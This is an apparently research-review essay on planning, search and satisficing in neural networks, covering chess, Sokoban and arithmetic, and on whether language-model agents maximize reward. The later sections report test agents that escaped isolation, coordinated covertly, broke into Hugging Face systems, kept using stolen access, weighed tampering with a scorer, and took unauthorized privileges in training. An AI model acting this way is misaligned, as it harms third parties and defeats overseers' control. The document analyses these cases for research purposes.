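A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce as it runs. While the web-page agent is compressing an image, a probe might predict from its activations that it will clear a cache ten steps later. A correct prediction would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it or that planning produced it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs far in advance, though counting in twos takes no planning.

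To test whether a network acts on the plan that a probe detects, researchers alter the activations until the probe detects a different plan, then check whether the network's actions change to match. In a related method, *activation patching*, they run the network on two slightly different inputs and copy some of the activations from the second run into the first. If the output changes a lot, it must depend on information in those activations.

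Probing and patching can give different results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three families of language model complete rhyming couplets. In all three, a probe could predict the upcoming rhyme from activity at the end of the first line, more accurately in larger models. But patching that activity had almost no effect on the rhyme in any model except Gemma-3-27B. The others depended throughout on the word they had to rhyme with.

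A plan can drive behaviour without coming from search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard for planning, which requires the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

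### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaGo, combines a policy network with programmed search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check what it stores about each one.

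The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activity from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time.

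Patching the square where White's *second* move would land, in the tenth layer, lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares lowered them by 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. A probe also predicted the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

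This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions that seemed to need look-ahead. They also tested only one line of play, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives. Leela's network learned by imitating the choices of a programmed search, so its look-ahead could be a compressed copy of that search. This makes the result weaker evidence about what training on reward alone would produce.

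*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and found a weak but detectable signal. Cruz also examined 609 positions with two about equally good continuations. Disrupting a later move in one continuation often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it were comparing both. But which component of the network mattered most depended on whether checkmate was near. Cruz says he can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A set of look-ahead routines that each respond to certain kinds of position would have something in common with both search and heuristics.

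### When a habit overrides the look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's chess network would play if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found still operated in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.

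In 87% of these puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Later layers gave more weight to safety, such as reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted one late layer to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same adjustment solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved.

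The network chose safe moves in positions where it could have won. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies its training targets on these positions, the search put 93% of its weight on the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have favored the win, but they probably never came up. The network seems to have applied a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games to positions where it loses. Without the search result, its moves might suggest that training had selected for caution even when a win was available. The causal tests cover only one network, but they show that finding look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to predict what it will do.

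### Planning without a model in Sokoban

Sokoban provides a cleaner test of training on reward. In this puzzle, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, and gains 10 for finishing. The network in these studies, called DRC, passes each observation through three layers three times before it acts, and carries its activations over to the next step. Turner limited the argument for heuristics to model-free training, which is how DRC was trained.

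Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off each square, and from which direction the agent would next enter that square. Together the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

They then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way. Normally it took the short one. They changed its activations to represent the long one, and counted how often it solved the level that way:

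| Route changed | Success, by layer | Success with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

These levels were simple and made for the purpose. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could redirect a box in the direction they chose 49% of the time, and in at least one of the three alternative directions 82% of the time. When they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, so it wasn't just playing back a stored route.

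The 2024 study found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it didn't search in the strict sense. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, revised this picture by working out much of the mechanism from the network's weights:

1. Squares next to boxes and targets become active, with separate units for each direction of movement.
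2. The activity spreads one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it, leaving room for another route.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The network builds competing partial plans and discards those that fail, which is much closer to search than to a list of responses. The spread of activity also encodes where a push would move a box, so model-free training produced part of a model of the environment inside the network. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same main parts.

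It isn't a general search algorithm, though, because on boards much larger than those in training, the activity fades before the ends meet. In a zigzag corridor, the network failed on grids wider than 15 squares, but strengthening some of its weights by 20% let it solve grids up to 25 squares wide.

### Stopping at the first complete plan

The Sokoban network chooses between plans more like Simon's satisficer than a maximizer. Once one complete path connects a box to a target, its stronger activity suppresses the other paths. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 2025 by inserting two unfinished paths into the network's activations, one 13 squares long when complete and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which would take six more pushes and reduce the reward by 0.6. When the long path was missing three squares and the short one two,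 the network kept the short one.

The network doesn't seem to compare the lengths of finished plans. It usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path has fewer squares to fill in and is finished sooner. In the first test, the two paths finished together, and the longer one won because its straight run had built up stronger activity. This evidence comes from one level with artificially planted plans, but it is consistent with the mechanism found in the weights.

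Training pushed this network towards the highest expected reward, and it became good at Sokoban. It learned a procedure that accepts the first workable plan it finds. In training, that plan is usually the shortest, so the procedure looks like maximizing. Its behavior differs from maximizing only when something causes it to find a longer plan first.

Search and maximizing are therefore separate properties. The web-page agent could have any combination of them:

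| How it chooses | Accepts enough speed | Gets the most speed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the results of repairs | Makes the first repair that it predicts will bring the page under 200 milliseconds | Predicts the result of every repair and makes the fastest |
| Follows learned cues | Stops when the tool prints "passed" | Applies a fixed sequence of repairs that happens to be the best one for every page it meets |

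Suppose the agent considers three repairs, in order, that would bring the page to 190, 170 and 120 milliseconds. A search that accepts the first adequate repair stops at 190 after one prediction, while a search for the fastest makes three predictions and chooses 120. Both repairs meet a target of 200, so a pass/fail reward doesn't favour the longer search. It would favour the shorter one if predictions used up steps that the agent needed.

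Heuristics can also achieve the maximum reward. In noughts and crosses, a player who looks up a good move for each position in a table never loses, despite never looking ahead. Finding search or heuristics inside a network is therefore not evidence of whether it maximizes or satisfices.

### How long the network plans before it acts

A planner also has to decide how much to compute before acting. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, losing 0.1 of reward per step. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on levels of medium difficulty, and most started within the first five steps.

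The circling seems to give the agent more time to plan. On hard levels, the probe's score for how well the plan matched the agent's later moves was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at similar points in other episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. In new agents trained with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced much of the circling.

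Finishing a level earns 10, so an extra step of planning is worth the reward it loses if it raises the chance of finishing by one percentage point. An agent that plans for longer when its plan is poor, and starts pushing once the plan is good enough, may therefore be close to maximizing expected reward. Simon allowed for this case, in which satisficing does as well as optimizing once the effort of searching is counted. However, nobody has shown that the agent stops planning at the best moment, and it solves more levels when researchers force it to wait.

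### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

The clearest evidence for heuristics comes from language models doing arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models problems such as 226 − 68 to answer without writing out any steps. A person would subtract digit by digit and borrow where necessary. The researchers looked for the units that produced the models' answers. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, about 200 units in each of the later layers were enough to produce them.

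Most of these units responded to a simple pattern. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more likely as an answer. Suppose a second unit does the same for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers between 155 and 165. The first two units both make 158, 168 and 178 more likely, and the third adds only to 158. Together they produce the right answer, although none of them does the subtraction.

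An automatic test matched 91% of the important units to patterns of this kind. Switching off all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. In a second model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 units per layer whose patterns fitted the problem brought accuracy close to zero. So the answers depend on these rules, which do more than accompany some hidden algorithm.

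Nikankin and colleagues' result may not extend to other models. The models they studied treat a number such as 226 as one symbol, which makes the digit-by-digit method hard to use, and they say that models that read separate digits might work differently. The models also learned by predicting text, so the result doesn't show what training on reward would produce.

### Planning inside language models

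Later work found that language models also sometimes plan. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the model already represented "rabbit" as the last word of the next line after a first line about grabbing a carrot. Changing that representation changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

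Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the text that comes before it. Their simplest test uses the incomplete sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant".

They tested open Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All of them usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. In sentences that called for "an", switching off the units that represented the planned word made the correct article less likely, and boosting them corrected many of the models' mistakes. In sentences that called for "a", neither made much difference. The models seem to write "a" by default and to need the plan only when "a"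 is wrong. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, by contrast, habit overrode the plan.

Evidence about longer plans is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets, they often had a rhyme ready in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in 23 open models, some with as few as 1 billion parameters. The results may differ partly because *What's the plan?* steers models by changing their activations. Hanna and Ameisen could also bring out some planning in prose by steering models towards chosen words. Steering can show that a model is able to write towards a word it has been given, but not that it would have chosen the word in advance by itself.

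None of these experiments shows a language model internally comparing several plans and choosing the best. They also do not cover plans that a model writes down as it reasons.

### More training, harder tasks and larger models

The evidence so far doesn't show search replacing heuristics as training goes on, which we might expect if harder tasks or longer training turned heuristics into search. In the Sokoban network, the mechanism that suppresses competing plans was in place after 19 million of 2 billion training steps, and it only grew stronger after that. Bush and colleagues found that the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when its plans became readable.

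Afterwards, the benefit of extra time on hard levels rose until about 200 million steps and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly declined. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) guess that the network learned better heuristics for when to stop and plan. It might also have become faster at planning, or learned to recognize familiar situations without needing a plan.

Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 training steps, the earliest that did arithmetic well, to 143,000. These versions show no sign of a switch from narrow rules to a general algorithm for arithmetic. Narrow rules already produced most of the correct answers at 23,000 steps, and further training added more rules and refined them. A general algorithm might still appear with much more training.

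Model size has a clearer effect, at least on simple plans. Hanna and Ameisen's mid-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had some of the units needed to plan "an accountant", but far fewer of them were active when the model got the article wrong. Their analysis of internal mechanisms stops at 14 billion parameters, so any conclusion drawn from it about today's leading models is a guess.

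The contrast between arithmetic and Sokoban fits the idea that search is useful where fixed responses fail. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of subtractions, whereas the right push in Sokoban can depend on a wall at the other end of the board, and the network trained on 900,000 different levels. But the Sokoban network also learned from reward, runs its layers repeatedly, and has activations laid out like the board, which makes it easy to extend a path square by square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that doesn't repeat its layers, so repetition can't be the whole explanation, though they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. A better test would be to train the same network on two sets of levels, one that simple rules can solve and one that they can't, and compare the mechanisms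 that develop.

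## Whether language-model agents behave like maximizers

A language-model agent's behaviour is harder to interpret than that of a chess or Sokoban network, whose designers built a single goal into the reward. The agent gets its goal in words, often has to balance it against other instructions, and may work for hours or days. It can pass up reward because it misread the request or lost track of what it was doing.

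### What each position predicts

The web-page agent might face three situations. In the first, the page already loads in 180 milliseconds and the target is 200. In the second, the agent can reach the target only by breaking a rule, such as one against editing the timing tool. In the third, it has 500 pages to speed up and nobody checks on it for a day.

| Situation | Robust satisficer | Maximizer of expected reward | Context-dependent heuristics |
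|---|---|---|---|
| The page meets the target | Stops once it is confident of the result | Continues if more work could raise its reward | Stops or continues depending on cues, such as the word "passed" |
| Only breaking a rule would meet the target | May treat the rule as a second requirement and report failure | Breaks the rule if it expects more reward that way | Depends on whether similar rule-breaking paid off in training |
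| There are 500 pages | Applies the same standard to each page | Divides its effort to get the most reward overall | May drift as its surroundings stop resembling training |

An agent that stops at 180 milliseconds when the target is 200 may be satisficing, or it may have run out of ideas. Tightening the target to 150 should make a satisficer resume work, but it won't help an agent with no ideas left. Keeping the target at 200 and rewarding each further millisecond saved should make a reward maximizer keep working, but not a strict satisficer.

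Brennan and colleagues also suggest varying the value of a task that conflicts with a rule. An agent that adds up the two aims with fixed weights will break the rule more often as the task becomes more valuable, even where people never approve of breaking it. An agent that has learned separately, for each situation, how often each choice is rewarded won't do this. Changing only the task's value could therefore show whether an agent is trading its aims against each other on one scale.

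### Consistent preferences in one-letter answers

Language models look most like maximizers when they only have to answer with a single letter. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to reply "A" or "B" to say which it preferred. The researchers asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then fitted a utility to every outcome. Each utility is a bell curve with its own mean and variance. Let $d$ be the first outcome's mean minus the second's, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their variances. The probability that the model prefers the first outcome is then:

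$$\Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time. The model's preferences are more coherent the better a single set of utilities predicts all its choices.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of options were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random within each pair would have made a quarter of the triples circular. The value that larger models gave to a gamble also came closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility requires.

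Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is well short of consistent maximization. Naming a painting also requires no sacrifice, so these answers don't establish that the same utilities would guide an agent through a long task.

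The forced choice also hides the preference gaps that Thornley described. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time once the order is swapped, and the analysis treats this as indifference. It would also treat a model with a preference gap between the outcomes as indifferent. Slightly improving one outcome, as in Thornley's egg and dollar example, would distinguish a gap from indifference.

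A satisficer can also have coherent preferences, so the shape of the utilities matters more than their coherence. For goods that come in different amounts, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve that rises with the logarithm of the amount, and it often matched the models' choices very well. On this curve, going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The models' answers therefore showed diminishing returns, but no point at which more stopped being better.

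Choices about time fit the coherence story less well. The researchers offered models 1,000 dollars now or a different amount up to 60 months later. Larger models' answers more closely matched *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a delay matters less the further away it is. This kind of discounting can make preferences reverse as time passes. For example, a model that divides the value of money by $1 + 0.1n$ when it is $n$ months away prefers 1,000 dollars now to 1,500 in six months, which is worth about 938. If both payments are delayed by two more years, they are worth 294 and 375, so the model prefers the 1,500. Someone could therefore charge it to swap the 1,000 for the 1,500, then charge it again two years later to swap back. The experiment didn't test for such reversals, because one of the payments was always immediate.

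These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. The smaller models may have been inconsistent because they barely understood the outcomes they were ranking. Repeating the questions with very simple outcomes would test this, and comparing each model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that training had made its preferences more coherent.

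### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Long tasks give a less tidy picture. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results scatter around that average. The main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes cancel out on average.

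In the coding experiments, each attempt scores 1 or 0 on each of several automatic tests. If the web-page agent passes a particular test with probability $p$, its error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$:

| Attempts that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

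For a single test, then, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that becomes more reliable also becomes more "incoherent". With several tests, it also depends on where the failures fall. An agent that always passes one test and always fails another has an error-incoherence of 0, while an agent that passes each of them half the time has the same average score but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

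Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding and questions about AI safety. In every case, variance accounted for more of the error on questions where models reasoned longest or took the most actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the *same* question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent. Neither difficulty nor the link between incoherence and pass rate is therefore likely to explain the whole result.

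Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy.

A simpler experiment shows how this can happen even when a model has a definite objective. The researchers trained networks to imitate an optimizer minimizing a function step by step. Larger networks got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to stay on course over many steps.

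High variance is therefore not good evidence that an agent lacks a goal. The web-page agent might have the goal of making the page as fast as possible and still break a different part of the site on each attempt. Limited ability is the most natural explanation here, because small mistakes accumulate unless something corrects them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini over groups of up to 32 attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias didn't change. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also made most of them slightly more consistent.

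The study can't detect satisficing because its questions and tests give no credit beyond a correct answer. Detecting it would require a task with a continuous score. Suppose the web-page agent works on the same page 100 times with a target load time of 200 milliseconds. If the agent satisfices, the load times should cluster a little below 200, or a little below 150 if the target is 150. If it maximizes speed, they should cluster near the fastest it can achieve, whatever the target. The variance could be the same in both cases.

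Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched the intended one. They expect that with a badly specified objective, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, so a model could become very reliable at producing the wrong result.

### Keeping a quantity in range

The BioBlue tests, which Roland Pihlakas and colleagues published in 2025, examine bounded goals directly. A language model plays many turns in a simple text-based simulation. In one kind of task, it has to keep a quantity near a set level, much as an animal regulates its temperature, so too much is as bad as too little. In others, it has to manage more than one quantity.

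Models often managed this at first. In some runs, they later pushed a quantity ever higher or pursued one objective and neglected the others, and they usually didn't recover. A satisficer would have no reason to do this, and neither would a model maximizing the score described in the instructions, because that score falls once the quantity leaves its range.

The early success makes a failure to understand the task an unlikely explanation. Training on many tasks where more is better may have left the model with a tendency to increase things, which takes over when the original instructions are far back in the text. Alternatively, the model may be continuing a pattern. After a few increases in a row, its own record looks like text in which a number keeps going up, and pretraining rewarded only plausible continuations of text.

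To test whether the drift comes from a pattern in the record of earlier turns or from a preference for more, an experimenter could stop a run that has started to drift and give the model the same current state without that record. If the model goes back to regulating the quantity, the pattern was probably responsible. If it keeps increasing the quantity, a preference for more becomes a better explanation. Running the test on versions from before and after reinforcement learning would then indicate whether reward had created that preference.

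The BioBlue drift is compatible with the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues found, because whether a run drifts can vary between attempts even if the drift usually goes in the same direction.

### Agents that already had the answer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 of them joined the intrusion.

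Many of these agents may have had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags and could have received full marks by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so continuing to work after finding the flag did not raise their scores. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in many cases agents were still working to exploit Hugging Face days after finding the right flag, mostly because of how they thought the scorer worked.

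The agents' belief about the scorer explains their persistence better than a desire for more than a pass. Suppose an agent thinks that submitting now has a 30% chance of passing and that two more days of work would raise this to 50%. Under a pass/fail reward with no time penalty, the extra work is worth 0.2. The agent resembles Armstrong's satisficer, which keeps counting its paperclips to be sure it has enough. A robust satisficer and a maximizer of expected reward would both continue, so the persistence doesn't favour one explanation over the other. A more revealing test would be to tell the agents, credibly, that the scorer checked only the flag. The satisficer and the maximizer should then both submit it and stop, whereas an agent that was persisting out of habit might carry on.

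Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that considered tampering with the scoring process when it already had a flag it expected to pass. It put the chance that tampering would help at under 5%, and the risk that it would ruin the submission at perhaps more than 20%, so it decided not to tamper and to "keep simple". An agent that sought only to maximize its probability of passing would reason the same way.

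### Helping, refusing and holding back

Other agents ended their runs early or risked breaking their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked. A few reasoned that they had little to lose, because they expected the scorer to fail them for having already seen the flag. But agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some described this as altruistic. An agent that cared only about reward in its own episode would have no reason to share them unless it expected help in return.

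OpenAI attributes the incident to collaboration its models had learned in training. Some training tasks gave agents an official tool for working together, and OpenAI believes the habit spread to tasks where they were supposed to work alone. When it reviewed the training records, it found rare cases of collaboration on solo tasks from before the incident. This fits the third position, which predicts that a response useful in one setting can appear in another.

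The refusals also look like separate reactions to particular actions. One agent saw the intrusion as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines. A third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a user of the company, to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. If the agents put fixed weights on the task and on avoiding harm, they must have judged the email more harmful than breaking into the company's systems, or much less useful. It seems more likely that the email triggered a specific reluctance that the intrusion didn't. Experimenters could test this by describing equally harmful and equally useful actions in different words. The wording should make little difference if the agents are weighing harm against usefulness.

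Of the 533 agents that found the messages and were active during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent actually alerted one.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 90% figure describes only those that had already found the message board. The investigators' roughly 1,300 transcripts came mainly from searches for agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion. The investigators had six days and far more text than they could read, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. The AI analysts tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, labeling 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators didn't check these labels closely, and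 the model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the incident.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI found that training had already rewarded agents for similar conduct. In one task, an agent had to give a post a particular update time, but the page had no setting for this. The agent obtained privileges it wasn't supposed to have, changed the time and received a positive reward. This kind of probing became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

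That fits the policy-gradient account, in which reward makes successful actions more probable whether or not anyone intended them. But the evidence is a retrospective look at one run, with no comparison run in which such actions weren't rewarded. As Brennan and colleagues point out, observations of the incident don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. OpenAI could test this by retraining a model from the same starting point with those rewards removed.

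Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the message board. They may have had more chances to find it, rather than becoming more ruthless as they worked longer. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of finding the board at each step, it has about a 10% chance of finding it within 100 steps and a 63% chance within 1,000. Comparing the rate per step early and late in a run would show whether the agents' inclinations changed.

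In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is evidence against a fixed drive to pass at any cost, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking. An agent told to stay within bounds may conclude that a grader will penalize it for going outside them.

Limited ability explains why the agents couldn't solve some tasks as intended, but not why they then attacked another company. The reward is at least part of the explanation, because a pass/fail reward gives an agent no reason to give up. If an agent thinks a task is 90% likely to be impossible and that continuing has a 1% chance of producing a pass, the expected reward is 0.01 for continuing and 0 for stopping. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for correctly identifying broken tasks or stopping safely.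 If correctly reporting an impossible task earned 0.5, the expected reward for reporting this one would be 0.45. For a task with only a 10% chance of being impossible, it would be 0.05, so an agent with a good chance of solving the task would still do better by trying.

### Settling for a first idea

In other work, models stop too soon. The research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. An agent that overrates its first draft will stop early even if it is aiming for the best possible result, so this looks more like poor judgement than a low standard.

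*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar pattern in a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Two models, one of them a version of Claude Opus, started from working code that trained for longer than necessary. They improved on it by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training, a change both models found in every run. Most of the remaining gain came from adjusting settings. Both models also considered starting the training on smaller images, which enabled Claude Fable to set a record, but neither tried it.

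These models kept looking for gains after they had beaten the starting code, whereas a satisficer with that target would have stopped. But they looked only close to what they already had. They had thought of the better idea, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain why they searched so narrowly. They may have doubted that they could make that idea work.

The agents' training rewards could have the same effect. A low pass mark favours a small, certain gain over a risky one that is larger on average. Training on many tasks with low pass marks could therefore teach a model to prefer small, dependable changes, and it might still prefer them in a contest where only the final time counts.

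Two changes to the contest would help to separate these explanations. The first is to tell the models to use smaller images. If they still fail, ability is the obstacle. The second is to announce that only an improvement of, say, 40% will count. A satisficer or a model that maximizes its chance of passing should then stop tuning and try something bolder, while a model with a fixed habit of making small adjustments would keep making them.

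Stopping early isn't a general trait of these models either. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, and as commonly going beyond what the user asked for. This is a commentator's impression, not a controlled test. If it is right, the same model settles too early in open-ended research and does too much on ordinary assignments, which would be odd for an agent with a single standard of "enough". Giving it both kinds of task with the same explicit stopping rule would show whether the difference comes from the model's aims or from how it guesses what each task requires.
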